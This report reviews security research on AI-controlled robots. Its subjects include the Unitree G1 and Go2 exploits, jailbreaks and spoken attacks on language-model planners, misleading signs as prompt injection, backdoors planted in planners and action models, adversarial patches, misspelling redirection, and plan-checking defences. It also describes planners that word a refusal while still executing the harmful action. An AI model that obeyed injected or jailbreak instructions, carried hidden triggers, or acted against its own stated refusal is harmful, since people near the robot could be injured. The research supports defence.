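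Mayoral-Vilches's full report states in its abstract that the robot sent audio and visual data to outside servers, but the shorter paper doesn't go that far. The team saw sound and video streams inside the robot, along with software for sending video to the cloud, but could not confirm that any sound or video left it. The traffic measurement leaves room for suspicion, though. The robot's 4.6-kilobyte reports, sent every 300 seconds, average about 0.12 kilobits a second, while the paper gives the traffic to the main server as roughly 1,030 kilobits a second, more than 8,000 times as much. The higher figure may describe a short burst, or the connection may have carried something else, but *Cybersecurity AI* does not explain the difference.

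Unitree denies collecting private or sensitive data without consent. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) reports the company's position that its robots work offline by default, connect to the internet only with the user's authorisation, and then send only basic data, such as serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's region. The reports that Alias read mostly fit that description. But Alias disputes Unitree's account of consent and where the data goes, because it found that the robot gave its user no notice and describes the servers as Chinese infrastructure. According to Humanoid Guide, no independent audit had resolved the dispute as of September 2026.

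The evidence is stronger for a different privacy flaw. The G1's middleware does not encrypt the sensor data it carries, so someone on the same local network can intercept sound and video without access to Unitree's servers.

Alias also tested whether a hacked G1 could serve as a base for attacks on other systems. The team installed Alias's own AI hacking agent on the robot and pointed it at Unitree's cloud. The agent listed the robot's connections and tried to log in to a server anonymously, but the server rejected the login. It then prepared logins that used the robot's credentials. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not let it try them. The test shows that an agent can run on the robot and plan an attack from a trusted position, but not that the attack would succeed. The paper recommends AI-powered defences of the kind Alias makes, but it did not test any.

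### DARKNAVY: radio, voice and cloud

In late 2025, Shipei Qu and Zikai Xu, two researchers at DARKNAVY, an independent security firm based in Singapore and Shanghai, took over a Unitree humanoid by speaking to it at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) reports that they then used the robot, which was online, to infect a second one that had no internet connection in less than three minutes. On the researchers' command, a hacked robot walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground.

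Fanatical Futurist reports that the two robots were linked by NFC, the radio used in contactless payment. This may be a mistranslation, because NFC normally works over a few centimetres. In their summary of later work on Unitree's robots, the researchers write of "near-field radios" and name Bluetooth and LoRa, a radio normally used for long-range, low-power links.

Qiao (2025) reports in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* that Qu took about a minute to gain control of a Unitree humanoid in front of a reporter from the news service Yicai. The light on the robot's head turned from blue to red, and the robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. The team had bypassed the official controller to command the motors directly, so an owner could not have used that controller to stop the robot.

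Qu, Xu and their colleague Xuangan Xiao explained their methods in December 2025 at 39C3, a hacker congress in Hamburg. One method used the radio link to the G1's handheld controller. heise online's *39C3* reports that the link had no encryption, and that its identifying code was so short that the team could try every value. In a recorded demonstration, they steered a G1 they had never touched or paired with a controller. This attack works even if the robot is offline and its owner has made no mistake.

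Another method used the G1's AI agent, which relies on a ChatGPT model to turn spoken requests into actions. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao report that a single spoken or written sentence led the agent to run commands on the robot's computer with root access, which gives full control of the machine. They call this a jailbreak, meaning wording that makes a model do what it was trained to refuse. Tricking an ordinary chatbot produces a bad answer, but this jailbreak went further because Unitree had let the agent run commands as root. If Unitree had limited those commands more tightly, someone who fooled the model might still have made the robot wave or walk, but would not have gained root access.

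The team also found a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service. Combined with the attack on the agent, it could give an outsider root access, live camera video and control of the speaker on any G1 connected to the internet. No one has demonstrated this attack on thousands of robots at once. The researchers said Unitree had sold more than 50,000 G1s, far more than its share prospectus suggests, though their figure may include robot dogs.

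Xiao worked on the G1's movements. Unitree sells a cheaper version, the G1 Air, whose software blocks some complex movements. The team took two weeks to decipher the heavily obfuscated code that enforces this restriction. They then unlocked the blocked movements and added new ones, including hard punches at a test dummy, triggered by a spoken codeword. An owner might welcome the unlocked movements, since the robot's hardware already supports them. But if Unitree put a safety limit in the same software, someone with the same access could probably remove that too.

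DARKNAVY's researchers concluded that Unitree had put more effort into protecting its intellectual property than into protecting its customers. Unitree disguised its movement code but left the controller unencrypted, which supports their conclusion.

### UniBLEed: a key from the cloud

Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 EDU, the version for research and teaching, before publishing UniBLEed on 27 August 2026. Like UniPwn, his main attack began with the Bluetooth setup service, but it required the individual robot's own key, so Unitree seems to have stopped relying on one key for every unit.

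A nearby device could request the robot's key without pairing, but the robot sent the key encrypted, and only Unitree's cloud could decrypt it. Paganini quotes Laflamme as accepting that this was safe in theory. In practice, the cloud decrypted the key for anyone with a free Unitree account, because it checked that the account was genuine but not that it belonged to the robot's owner. DJI had omitted the same ownership check for its vacuums.

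With the key, an attacker could pass the robot's identity check and change its Wi-Fi settings. The program that handled those settings also had a buffer overflow. It did not check the length of incoming text, so text that was too long spilled into neighbouring memory and could change what the program did next. Laflamme used the overflow to get root access to the locomotion computer, which controls the robot's movement. The register of known vulnerabilities lists this route as CVE-2026-76640.

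CVE-2026-76639 is a separate route to the same computer. The G1's chatbot accepts files that add to its knowledge, but it did not properly check where it saved them. An attacker could place a file in a folder from which another program would run it with root access. Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* that both routes require the attacker to be close. The chatbot route needs a cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi, and the other needs Bluetooth.

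According to Laflamme, someone with this access could spy through the cameras and microphones, replace the robot's AI models or switch off its collision detection. Disabling collision detection would be especially dangerous in a robot this heavy. He tested the spread from robot to robot on only two G1s.

His title refers to any G1 within Bluetooth range, a broader claim than the public records support. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists only the EDU version, with firmware up to 1.5.2. The Hacker News notes that Unitree treats the standard G1 as a separate model and that nobody has confirmed whether the flaws affect other Unitree robots.

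### What Unitree has fixed

A firmware fix has to reach every robot, and some flaws need new hardware.

| Flaw in the G1 | Unitree's response | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | Said in September 2025 that it had completed most fixes and would send them out soon | Pandaily |
| Unencrypted link to the controller | Said that only the next hardware generation can fix it | heise online |
| UniBLEed: missing ownership check | Added the check to its cloud in July 2026 | The Hacker News |
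| UniBLEed: flaws in the robot's software | Released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September 2026, which reportedly blocks the attack | Modern Robotics & A.I. |

Laflamme has not checked the September firmware himself. The July change stopped his original attack, including the version that spread between robots. But The Hacker News notes that the Bluetooth route remained open to anyone who already had the robot's key or an account linked to it, so an attacker who collected keys before July might still have been able to use them on robots without the September firmware.

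The evidence on whether Unitree has fixed UniPwn is mixed. INCIBE lists G1 firmware up to version 1.4.4 as affected, which suggests that later versions are safe. The separate keys in UniBLEed also suggest a fix. But Humanoid Guide, citing Tech Times, reports that independent researchers had not documented a public patch and that the underlying identity check was still in use. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) shows the technology critic Benn Jordan running commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi password, eight months after UniPwn. His dog may have had old firmware, or Unitree may have replaced the shared key but left some of the settings unfiltered.

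Unitree's treatment of researchers has improved. It formed a security department in the second half of 2025 and opened a formal channel for reporting flaws that November. It paid Laflamme $5,000 for the two UniBLEed routes, and he described the cooperation as close to ideal. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026), which covers two flaws that he and a colleague had found earlier in the Go2 robot dog, he praised the security team but called it badly understaffed. During the Go2 case, however, the researchers gave Unitree a private link to their unpublished report, and a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted it on X. Someone had passed the link on, though Laflamme believed that the person who posted it had made an honest mistake.

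### Flaws that keep coming back

Unitree has fixed individual flaws faster than it has changed the habits that cause them. In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) recorded another critical command injection flaw, in the Go2. The flaw affects versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, which are older than the 1.1.13 update that Unitree released in February, so it may be an old mistake found late. OffSeq lists no known attacks that use it.

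Unitree's robots also tend to trust messages from inside their own network. One Go2 flaw that Laflamme described let anyone who could reach the robot dog's middleware send it a program to run as root, without a password. The G1's chatbot accepted files in much the same way. Unitree will probably leave the Go2 flaw open in EDU models, because researchers buy those models to run their own programs. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer whom Qiao interviewed, blamed the industry's stage of development. Makers leave remote login and low-level control switched on to help developers, whereas carmakers usually turn such functions off before sale.

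Secrets were also poorly protected in several cases, including the Go1's management key, the shared Bluetooth key and the G1's configuration files. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* describes a flaw in Unitree's protection of its firmware packages that appeared to affect every model on sale in February 2026. INCIBE knew of no public method for installing altered firmware on a robot without the owner's knowledge, so the flaw has so far been more useful to researchers studying the software than to attackers.

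Other makers may be no better at security. DARKNAVY took an hour to gain control of a robot dog made by Deep Robotics, another Chinese company, and Qiao found in December 2025 that neither Deep Robotics nor EngineAI had a security department.

### Can an owner run a G1 safely?

The Swiss university ZHAW bought a G1 for research and argues that its robot is secure. In ZHAW's *How secure are robots?*, the robotics expert Jorge Pena Queralta says the university does not connect it to the internet or use its Bluetooth. Staff control it through the EDU version's second computer, never leave it unattended and store it safely. He also says researchers must change the default password.

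These precautions work well against some attacks. A robot with no internet connection cannot send telemetry, and an attacker cannot reach it through Unitree's cloud. Storing the robot under supervision also keeps others from opening and using its ports.

Keeping a robot offline does less against nearby radio attacks. In UniBLEed, the attacker's device contacted the cloud, so the robot did not have to be online. The controller attack also works on an offline robot, and ZHAW's staff steer theirs with a remote, though Pena Queralta does not specify which kind. Leaving Bluetooth unused does not disable it. He acknowledges that the hardware is still in the robot and that the university would have to remove it or hack the robot to turn it off. Mayoral-Vilches gives owners similar advice: "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." But an update that fixes a flaw attackers could use may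 also remove the owner's only way to turn Bluetooth off.

The remaining risk is probably small for one robot kept mostly in storage, since an attacker would have to be within radio range while staff were using it. Pena Queralta does not extend his argument to homes. A family would probably pair the robot with a phone, connect it to the internet and leave it switched on within Bluetooth range of the neighbours.

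## Can words turn a robot against people?

Most of the attacks on the G1 used its radios or Unitree's cloud, but one needed only a spoken sentence, because the robot's AI agent could run commands with root access. Even without such a flaw, someone may be able to use words to make a robot act harmfully if a language model selects its actions.

### From a request to a movement

A language model that plans a robot's actions chooses them from a list. The robot's maker puts this list, along with a description of the robot, in a system prompt, a standing instruction that users don't normally see. The software adds each new request to this prompt, often with a description of the robot's surroundings. The model returns the actions it has chosen, and ordinary control software carries them out.

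Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues found in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) that the voice mode of Unitree's Go2 robot dog sent the user's words to an OpenAI model, apparently GPT-3.5, with a menu of 24 functions such as walking, sitting down and taking a picture. The robot then ran the code the model wrote.

When a chatbot refuses a request, nothing else happens, because text is its only output. A robot's planner produces both a reply for the user and a list of actions, and the two can conflict. The robot's control software follows the list regardless of the reply. *BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-3.5 planner that was ordered to attack someone with a knife. Its reply contained an apology and a refusal, but its action list still included moving the knife to the person.

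Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training concentrates on ordinary language, so models are worse at recognising harm in something that looks like code. They define a safe planner by scoring its reply and its action separately, 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, and multiplying the scores. A polite refusal paired with a harmful movement therefore scores 0.

A planner can also miss the harm because the instruction doesn't mention it. Walking forward one metre is harmless in an empty room but dangerous at the top of a staircase with someone on the next step. A model that would refuse an order to poison someone may accept an order to move a particular substance to that person's mouth.

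### Jailbreaks by the user

Robey and colleagues built RoboPAIR, a program that searches for jailbreaks automatically. One language model writes a request and the robot's model answers it. A third model scores how harmful the answer is, and a fourth checks whether the robot could run the resulting code. The first model receives the scores and tries again, for up to ten rounds. Successful requests often presented the harmful action as part of a film or a game.

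The team tested three systems on seven harmful tasks each, such as hitting a person or blocking an emergency exit, and tried every task five times.

| System | What the attacker had | Direct request | Second request with less detail | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 robot dog | Voice access through the phone app | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | Text access, plus knowledge of the system prompt and design | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
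| Nvidia's Dolphins, a driving model | The complete model | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The perfect scores are less certain than they look because the 35 trials were seven tasks repeated five times. If 35 independent trials all succeed, the true success rate is probably above 92%, but seven successes out of seven would support only a rate above about 65%. The Dolphins tests also involved no car, since the model watched short video clips and wrote driving plans.

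The second requests needed no special program. For example, after the Go2 refused to deliver a bomb by walking forward and sitting down, the researchers asked it only to walk forward and sit down. They counted it as a successful attack if the robot complied, because the earlier request was still in the model's memory. This standard may be too strict, since a robot that refused to walk and sit would be useless to an honest owner. Robey and colleagues accept that the same movement can be harmful or harmless depending on the situation.

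One of their results is harder to dispute. The Go2's menu included a function that switched off obstacle avoidance, and the researchers got the model to use it. The dog would then walk into whatever was in front of it. Unitree could have prevented this by leaving the function off the menu, no matter how easy the model was to fool.

Zhang and colleagues tested two robot arms with a GPT-4-turbo planner that took spoken requests. The attacker knew nothing about the model and could only talk to it. Each kind of attack used 35 harmful requests, and on average the arms carried out about 24 of them (69%). When the researchers made the same kinds of request directly, without a jailbreak, the arms carried out 8 (23%).

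In a larger test without a physical robot, simply asking worked 25% of the time. Jailbreaks written for chatbots worked 14% of the time or less, because the model dropped its role as a robot and produced only talk. Jailbreaks written for robots worked between 65% and 83% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a defence that compares the planner's reply with its actions. On LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, it cut the success rate of attacks that exploit a mismatch between the two from 36% to 21%. It hardly affected attacks that reword a harmful request as innocent steps (60% to 58%), because the reply and the actions agree in those attacks.

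An owner who wants to hit someone with a robot dog can usually steer it into them with the remote control. Jailbreaks therefore seem more worrying when the speaker is someone the owner never meant to put in control.

### Speech from a bystander

At the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, presenters demonstrated an attack called Kinetic Prompt Injection on a Unitree Go2 robot dog. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the dog attacked a person after people talked to it, without a conventional hack. The demonstration shows that speech can be enough to turn a commercially available robot against a person. Estimating how often the attack works would take repeated trials with different voices, distances and levels of background noise.

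The main difference from RoboPAIR is the access an attacker needs. Robey and colleagues spoke to their Go2 through Unitree's phone app, so an attacker using their method would need a phone connected to the robot. If a robot takes orders through its own microphone, anyone within earshot can try an attack.

A household could limit this risk by having its robot obey only familiar voices. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) point out in *CHAI* that such checks assume a known group of trusted people, which doesn't exist on a public street or in a disaster zone. A hospital robot that ignored strangers would also ignore a visitor asking it to move out of the way.

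A bystander could also exploit a robot's caution. A well-designed planner should stop when someone shouts that a child is in the way, so a false shout could halt it in the middle of a job. Telling the planner to ignore such warnings would make it ignore the true ones too.

### Text in the scene

Some planners use models that read text in camera images and may treat it as an instruction. Attackers can exploit this through a form of prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the models read. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes CHAI as the first academic study of such attacks on embodied AI.

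In CHAI, the attacker places a sign where the robot's camera will see it and never touches the robot or its software. To prepare the sign, however, the attacker needs to know the robot's task and system prompt and be able to send test images to the model the robot uses. A language model proposes short phrases, and the attacker keeps the promising ones. A search program then tries combinations of phrase and colour on several images of the scene and concentrates on those that work best.

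The researchers first tested a simulated drone that had to choose between two roofs for an emergency landing. Without a sign, it always chose the clear roof. When they put up a sign falsely labeling the cluttered roof as safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

They then tested a small real vehicle with another vehicle parked in its path. GPT-4o looked at photographs from the moving vehicle's camera and decided whether to stop or proceed. It wrongly chose to proceed in about 4% of cases with no sign, 88% with a printed sign on the parked vehicle, and 93% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate was 17% with no sign, and 54% and 42% with the two sign positions respectively. These are rates of wrong decisions about photographs, not collision rates.

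One of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned that the vehicle might hit something but cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. This suggests that better obstacle detection alone would not stop the attack.

An improvised sign would probably work much less often than an optimised one. On images of the landing task, well-chosen words in plain black and white worked on GPT-4o about 26% of the time, compared with 73% when the program had also optimised the colours. Poorly chosen words in optimised colours worked only 6% of the time. Optimised signs can be reused, since they worked almost as well on GPT-4o with images that were not used in the search, at 71% for the landing task. They also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English, so people nearby might not understand a sign that the robot follows.

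Burbano and colleagues argue against defending robots by stopping them from reading text in their surroundings, because robots sometimes need that text, for instance when a road worker holds up a sign. They argue that a robot should instead judge whether an instruction suits its task and situation, but they did not build or test such a defence.

### A backdoor in the planner

The attacks described so far all mislead a model that its maker trained honestly. A backdoor, by contrast, is hidden behaviour that someone puts into the model beforehand and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In *MuTRAP*, a Binghamton University study, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor for household planners.

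Many robots can share one large model on a central server. A company can adapt it to a job such as kitchen work without changing the model itself, by training a small set of extra numbers that accompanies every request. MuTRAP hides the backdoor in these numbers. The attacker must supply some of the training examples or have access to the training itself, and someone must later get a trigger word into a request.

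The researchers taught seven open models to produce a harmful plan whenever a request contained either of two trigger words. The target plan had three steps: find a knife, pick it up and cut a hand. In tests, the models produced between 97% and 100% of these steps. This score gives partial credit for incomplete plans. In the worst case, 2.7% of the steps were missing. Each incomplete plan lacks at least one of its three steps, so at most 3 × 2.7%, or about 8%, of the plans were incomplete.

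Without a trigger, the backdoored planners avoided the harmful steps at least 99.4% of the time, and their average success on six household tasks in a simulator was no lower than that of clean planners. Someone who tested such a robot on everyday requests would be unlikely to notice the backdoor.

An attacker might want several triggers in case the owner discovers one. When the researchers trained a planner with ten hand-picked triggers, unrelated words also set off the attack up to 72% of the time. That would soon expose the attack, so they wrote a program to choose the triggers, which cut accidental activations to 2.5%.

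They also ran an attacked planner on a real robot arm, with toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a toy hand in front of it. When they asked the robot to serve an apple and included a trigger word, it put the apple on the board, picked up the knife and carried out the cutting step on the hand. The demonstration shows that a real arm can carry out such a plan. It doesn't show how often the arm would succeed, and the percentages above describe only written plans.

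MuTRAP needs more preparation than a sign or a spoken request, but it could reach more robots, because a company that bought poisoned training data would probably install the same extra numbers in every robot that does the same job.

### Checking the plan before the robot moves

Several of the same researchers developed a defence that could catch such plans. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model as a judge. The software first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the description of the room. The judge then examines one action at a time, using a record of earlier actions and the current state of each object. If it classifies an action as harmful, the robot stops. Otherwise, the software updates the record and moves to the next action.

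The record matters because harm can be spread across the steps of a plan. Pouring bleach into a cup, moving the cup and later serving coffee in it may each look harmless, especially if the robot does other chores in between.

The researchers tested the defence on *PROTEA*'s set of 1,438 household plans. They made the harmful plans by inserting dangerous steps into ordinary ones, so the test did not use MuTRAP's output. They compared step-by-step checking with a simpler method in which the judge reads the whole plan once. In the table, "correct alarms" is the share of alarms that were justified, and "harm caught" is the share of harmful plans that set off an alarm.

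| Judge | Whole plan: correct alarms | Whole plan: harm caught | Step by step: correct alarms | Step by step: harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 94% | 81% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 86% | 75% | 86% |
| Grok-3-mini | 93% | 96% | 69% | 95% |

Checking each step did not help these three judges catch more harm, and it caused many more false alarms. For example, they flagged a robot that was approaching a bin but had not yet thrown anything away. Step-by-step checking helped three other judges. Two of them, Phi-4 and Mixtral, caught only about half of the harmful plans when they read the whole plan at once, and substantially more when they checked each step.

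False alarms would matter more in a home than in this test, because almost all real requests are harmless. Assuming about half of the test plans were harmful, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly stopped about 3% of harmless plans when it checked each plan as a whole and about 28% when it checked each step. A family that made 20 ordinary requests a day would see a false alarm every day or two with whole-plan checks and five or six a day with step-by-step checks, which many families would switch off.

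Step-by-step checking also takes time. Over 18 sample plans, it needed 22 to 26 model calls per plan and added an average of 25 seconds with GPT-4o-mini and 204 seconds with Grok-3-mini. Each action takes two calls, so the delay is roughly 2 seconds per action with the faster model and 18 with the slower one. A two-second delay may be acceptable before a robot picks up a knife, but it is far too long for correcting a movement already under way.

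The defence also assumes that the judge is trustworthy and has an accurate description of the room. A misleading sign could corrupt that description, and the judge might then approve a dangerous plan for the same reason the planner proposed it.

### Old models, staged scenes and prior access

Most of these experiments used models that are now out of date, and newer ones may be harder to fool. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the three attacks succeeded 65% to 83% of the time against GPT-4-turbo and 45% to 54% against the later GPT-4o. But a more capable model isn't always safer. CHAI's signs fooled GPT-4o more often than they fooled the smaller InternVL, which Burbano and colleagues think is because GPT-4o reads text better.

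A robot also runs whatever model its maker chose, which may not be the newest. When Robey and colleagues tested the Go2 in 2024, it still appeared to use GPT-3.5, although their Jackal already used GPT-4o. The Black Hat demonstration suggests that people could still use words to make a Go2 take harmful actions two years later.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that automated jailbreaks such as RoboPAIR take a lot of computing power and require significant access to the model. That is a fair criticism of RoboPAIR, and MuTRAP requires even more access. But it doesn't apply to the spoken attacks on the robot arms, or to asking again with less detail, which worked almost as well as RoboPAIR.

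The researchers staged the scenes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real harm would require a weapon within the robot's reach and no basic safety monitoring. Kitchens have knives, but today's robots might still fail to use them. The planners tested in MuTRAP completed on average only 37% to 71% of simple simulated tasks such as turning on a light, whether or not they were attacked, and similar failures would spoil many harmful plans too.

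That protection is weakening. Anthropic found in its robotics tests that language models are improving quickly, and that newer ones are much better at adjusting their strategies and turning what they see into suitable actions. Models mostly fail when they have to control the joints directly, but they can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. Commercial humanoids already come with software for balancing and walking, so an attacker who misleads the model planning the robot's actions doesn't have to work out how to keep it upright and moving.

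## Can objects or false signals make a robot move wrongly?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces a robot's movements directly, so unlike with a language-model planner, there is no written plan for a second model to check first. Someone who can alter what the robot's cameras record may therefore be able to change the path of its arm.

### From image to movement

A VLA is a function,

*a* = *f*(*o*, *l*),

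where *o* is what the cameras and joint sensors record at one moment, *l* is the instruction and *a* is the movement. For a robot arm, *a* is usually seven numbers: three shift the hand, three rotate it and one opens or closes the gripper. After the robot moves, the cameras record a new *o* and the software calculates *f* again. An early mistake therefore changes every later image and can take the arm into positions that its training never covered.

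*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes *f* as having three parts. An encoder converts the image into numbers, a language model combines these with the instruction, and a decoder turns the result into a movement. Developers first train the encoder and the language model on pictures and text from the internet. They then train the VLA on recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person steering, until its movements resemble the recorded ones. Because the VLA learns by imitation, it has no separate rule against touching a hand unless the developers add one. Most security studies attack OpenVLA, which was trained on about 970,000 recordings, because anyone can download it.

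### What the attacker has to solve

Suppose an attacker adds something to the scene, such as a printed picture. Call the change *d*, and let *D* be the set of changes the attacker could really make, for example every picture that fits on a small sheet of paper. To make the robot fail, the attacker searches *D* for a *d* with which the movements *f*(*o* + *d*, *l*) ruin the task. To steer the robot, the attacker chooses a target movement *t* and searches for the *d* that makes the distance

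‖*f*(*o* + *d*, *l*) − *t*‖

as small as possible. The same picture has to work for every *o* along the way, as the arm moves and the light changes, so researchers test each candidate on many images.

The search is much easier for someone who has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because they can use calculus to find which way to change each pixel. Someone who sees only the model's actions has to try variations and infer the direction from the results. The method in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes 204,800 queries for one picture by default, which would take more than two days at one query a second.

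An attacker "seeing only the actions" must still feed edited images into the same model and read the exact movements it returns. Watching a robot in public doesn't give that access. Anyone can run these tests at home with OpenVLA, but with a company's private model, the attacker would need an account, a stolen copy or a robot of the same type.

### A ball and two posters

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern or object designed to make a vision model err. Three research groups tested such patches on vision-language-action models (VLAs) in 2026. In June, Wang, Han and colleagues, in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, designed posters using only images from the start of a task. In August, Han and colleagues published DURA, which makes patches that look like ordinary pictures. In September, Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *Exploiting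 Vulnerabilities*, wrapped a pattern around a ball. The table shows the share of tasks the robots completed with and without the attack.

| Attack | Model | What the attacker could see | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball (Yang and colleagues) | Pi0 | Actions only | 77% → 37% | 60% → 28% |
| Ball (Yang and colleagues) | RDT | Actions only | 60% → 27% | 43% → 18% |
| Poster from early images (Wang and colleagues) | OpenVLA | Some of the model's internal values | 76.5% → 19% | 72% → 12% and 58% → 8% |
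| Natural-looking patch (Han and colleagues) | OpenVLA | Actions only | 76.5% → 14% | One task, no rate |
| Natural-looking patch (Han and colleagues) | OpenVLA | Weights | 76.5% → 0% | One task, no rate |

The figures for the ball in simulation are averages over 13 tasks on a tidy desk. The 76.5% figure is OpenVLA's usual success rate on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks.

The ball has a radius of 3 centimetres, slightly smaller than a tennis ball. Finding its pattern took about a week on one high-end graphics processor. A smaller ball filled too few pixels to have much effect, and a larger one often extended past the edge of the image. When only one of the robot's three cameras had the ball in view, the success rate fell by 14 to 19 percentage points, about half the drop with all three.

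Yang and colleagues do not state how many attempts the real arm made. They also report no test with a plain ball, so part of the drop might come from having any unfamiliar object on the table. Han and colleagues ran a similar check in simulation, using an ordinary picture with no adversarial pattern. The picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5% and that of another model, π0-FAST, from 14.5% to 20.8%.

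The best evidence on a real robot is for the poster from early images. Wang and colleagues printed it 18 centimetres square and stood it in the workspace, facing the camera. In 50 attempts at each of two tasks, the arm's successes fell from 36 to 6 and from 29 to 4, far more than chance would explain. They too compared the poster with no poster, so an ordinary picture might have caused some of the same drop.

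The attack can work even if the attacker observes only a small part of a task. In simulated tasks of up to 520 steps, it made OpenVLA fail 81% of the time using images from the first 30 steps, and 59% of the time using only the first ten. The attacker also needed to know which parts of the image the model was weighting most heavily, information that is not normally available for a private model.

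All these figures count failed tasks, but a robot can fail without doing what the attacker wanted. So Han and colleagues also measured how many of the robot's steps matched a movement they had chosen, such as standing still. With the patch, 82% of steps matched when they had the model's weights and 67% when they saw only its actions. Without the patch, 25% matched, because a robot sometimes pauses anyway. A real Franka arm putting bread in a basket froze when the patch came into view, carried on when the researchers removed it, and froze again when they put it back.

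Simple image processing does not remove the problem. When Wang and colleagues blurred or compressed each image before it reached the model, the failure rate fell only from 81% to about 80%. DURA's patches still made OpenVLA fail 90% of the time under the strongest compression Han and colleagues tried.

### A misspelled instruction

Making a robot freeze is easy because it only has to repeat one action, but making it complete a different task requires a long series of correct movements. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, achieved this by changing the instruction, *l*, without changing the scene. In their main example, the robot is asked to put a bowl on the stove, but a small misspelling of "stove" makes it put the bowl on a plate instead.

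An attack counted as successful only if the text still read as the original request, did not mention the attacker's goal, and led the robot to complete that goal instead of the original task. In simulation, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven of nine VLAs, and 83% of the time on the most resistant one. They typically changed three or four characters. GR00T-N1, which Nvidia developed for humanoids, followed the attacker's version 97% of the time, although these tests used a simulated arm.

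These rates cover only cases where the model could normally do both tasks when asked plainly. A search program found the misspellings by trying many candidates and running the robot with the best ones, so a typical typing error is unlikely to have the same effect. To find where the change acted, the researchers replaced the model's internal values for the misspelled word with those from the correct spelling. The robot's first movements then no longer headed for the attacker's target. Doing the same for words such as "put" or "bowl" made little difference.

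The attack also worked on a real SO-100, a small desktop arm. The researchers tested three models on 20 tasks, with 15 attempts under each wording, and success at the original tasks fell sharply. They searched for the misspellings on the real arm, with someone resetting the objects between runs. An outsider would rarely get that much time with a victim's robot, though a similar robot might work instead.

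Someone who can edit an instruction could write a different one, so the misspelling helps the attacker mainly by hiding the change. A supervisor who read the log would see a nearly correct request. Correcting the spelling first cut the attack's success against one model, π0.5, from 95% to 32%. Replacing each instruction with the closest entry on a list of approved tasks cut it to 7%, and the robot kept 94% of its normal performance. A factory robot with 20 jobs could work from such a list, but a household robot would lose the ability to take requests in ordinary language, which is a major reason for using a VLA.

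### Backdoors in the training data

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can plant a backdoor instead of searching for a weakness later. In planners, the trigger can be a word in the request. Li and colleagues describe backdoors in vision-language-action (VLA) models with a wider range of triggers. In one, called GoBA, a common physical object in the camera's view sets off the hidden behaviour. DropVLA can require both a visual patch and a particular word, so people are less likely to discover it by accident. State Backdoor uses the position of the robot's joints at the start of a task as its trigger, so nothing in the room looks unusual.

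Poisoned recordings can enter a robot's training data in many ways. Open X-Embodiment, a popular training collection, combines about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions, and Li and colleagues warn that a small fraction of bad ones can be enough to plant a backdoor. Some companies also adapt models for customers who upload their own data, so a customer could plant a backdoor without having the full model.

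SilentDrift, another backdoor in the survey, exploits the way many VLAs save time by calculating a "chunk" of several movements from one image. SmolVLA, for example, made ten movements per image in the simulations by Puthumanaillam and colleagues. During a chunk, the arm moves without checking its surroundings. SilentDrift adds a growing error during this time, which starts and ends so smoothly that a monitor looking for sudden jerks would not detect it.

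Developers can try to remove a backdoor by retraining the parts of the model that produce the unwanted behaviour, but they have to know what that behaviour is. They can also penalise dangerous movements during training. SafeVLA, for instance, maximises success at the task while keeping the average penalty for unsafe behaviour below a limit. A well-hidden backdoor makes the robot do something very dangerous only on rare occasions, so the average can stay low.

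Another defence checks each movement, whatever caused it. A filter replaces the VLA's proposed movement *a* with the closest movement *s* that avoids a collision, meaning the one that minimises ‖*s* − *a*‖². This should help against patches, misspellings and backdoors. But Li and colleagues note that repeated corrections can push the robot into situations unlike those in its training, where it fails more often. The filter also needs the obstacles' positions, and it checks only geometry, so it would let a robot hand someone the wrong bottle.

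### False obstacles and false balance

Many robots locate obstacles with LiDAR, which sends out laser pulses and calculates distance from the time each reflection takes to return. An attacker can imitate a reflection by firing a laser pulse at the sensor at the right moment. Surve and colleagues cite researchers who used this technique to create phantom points or blind sectors in a common LiDAR unit. A phantom obstacle might make a robot stop, or turn and hit a real object.

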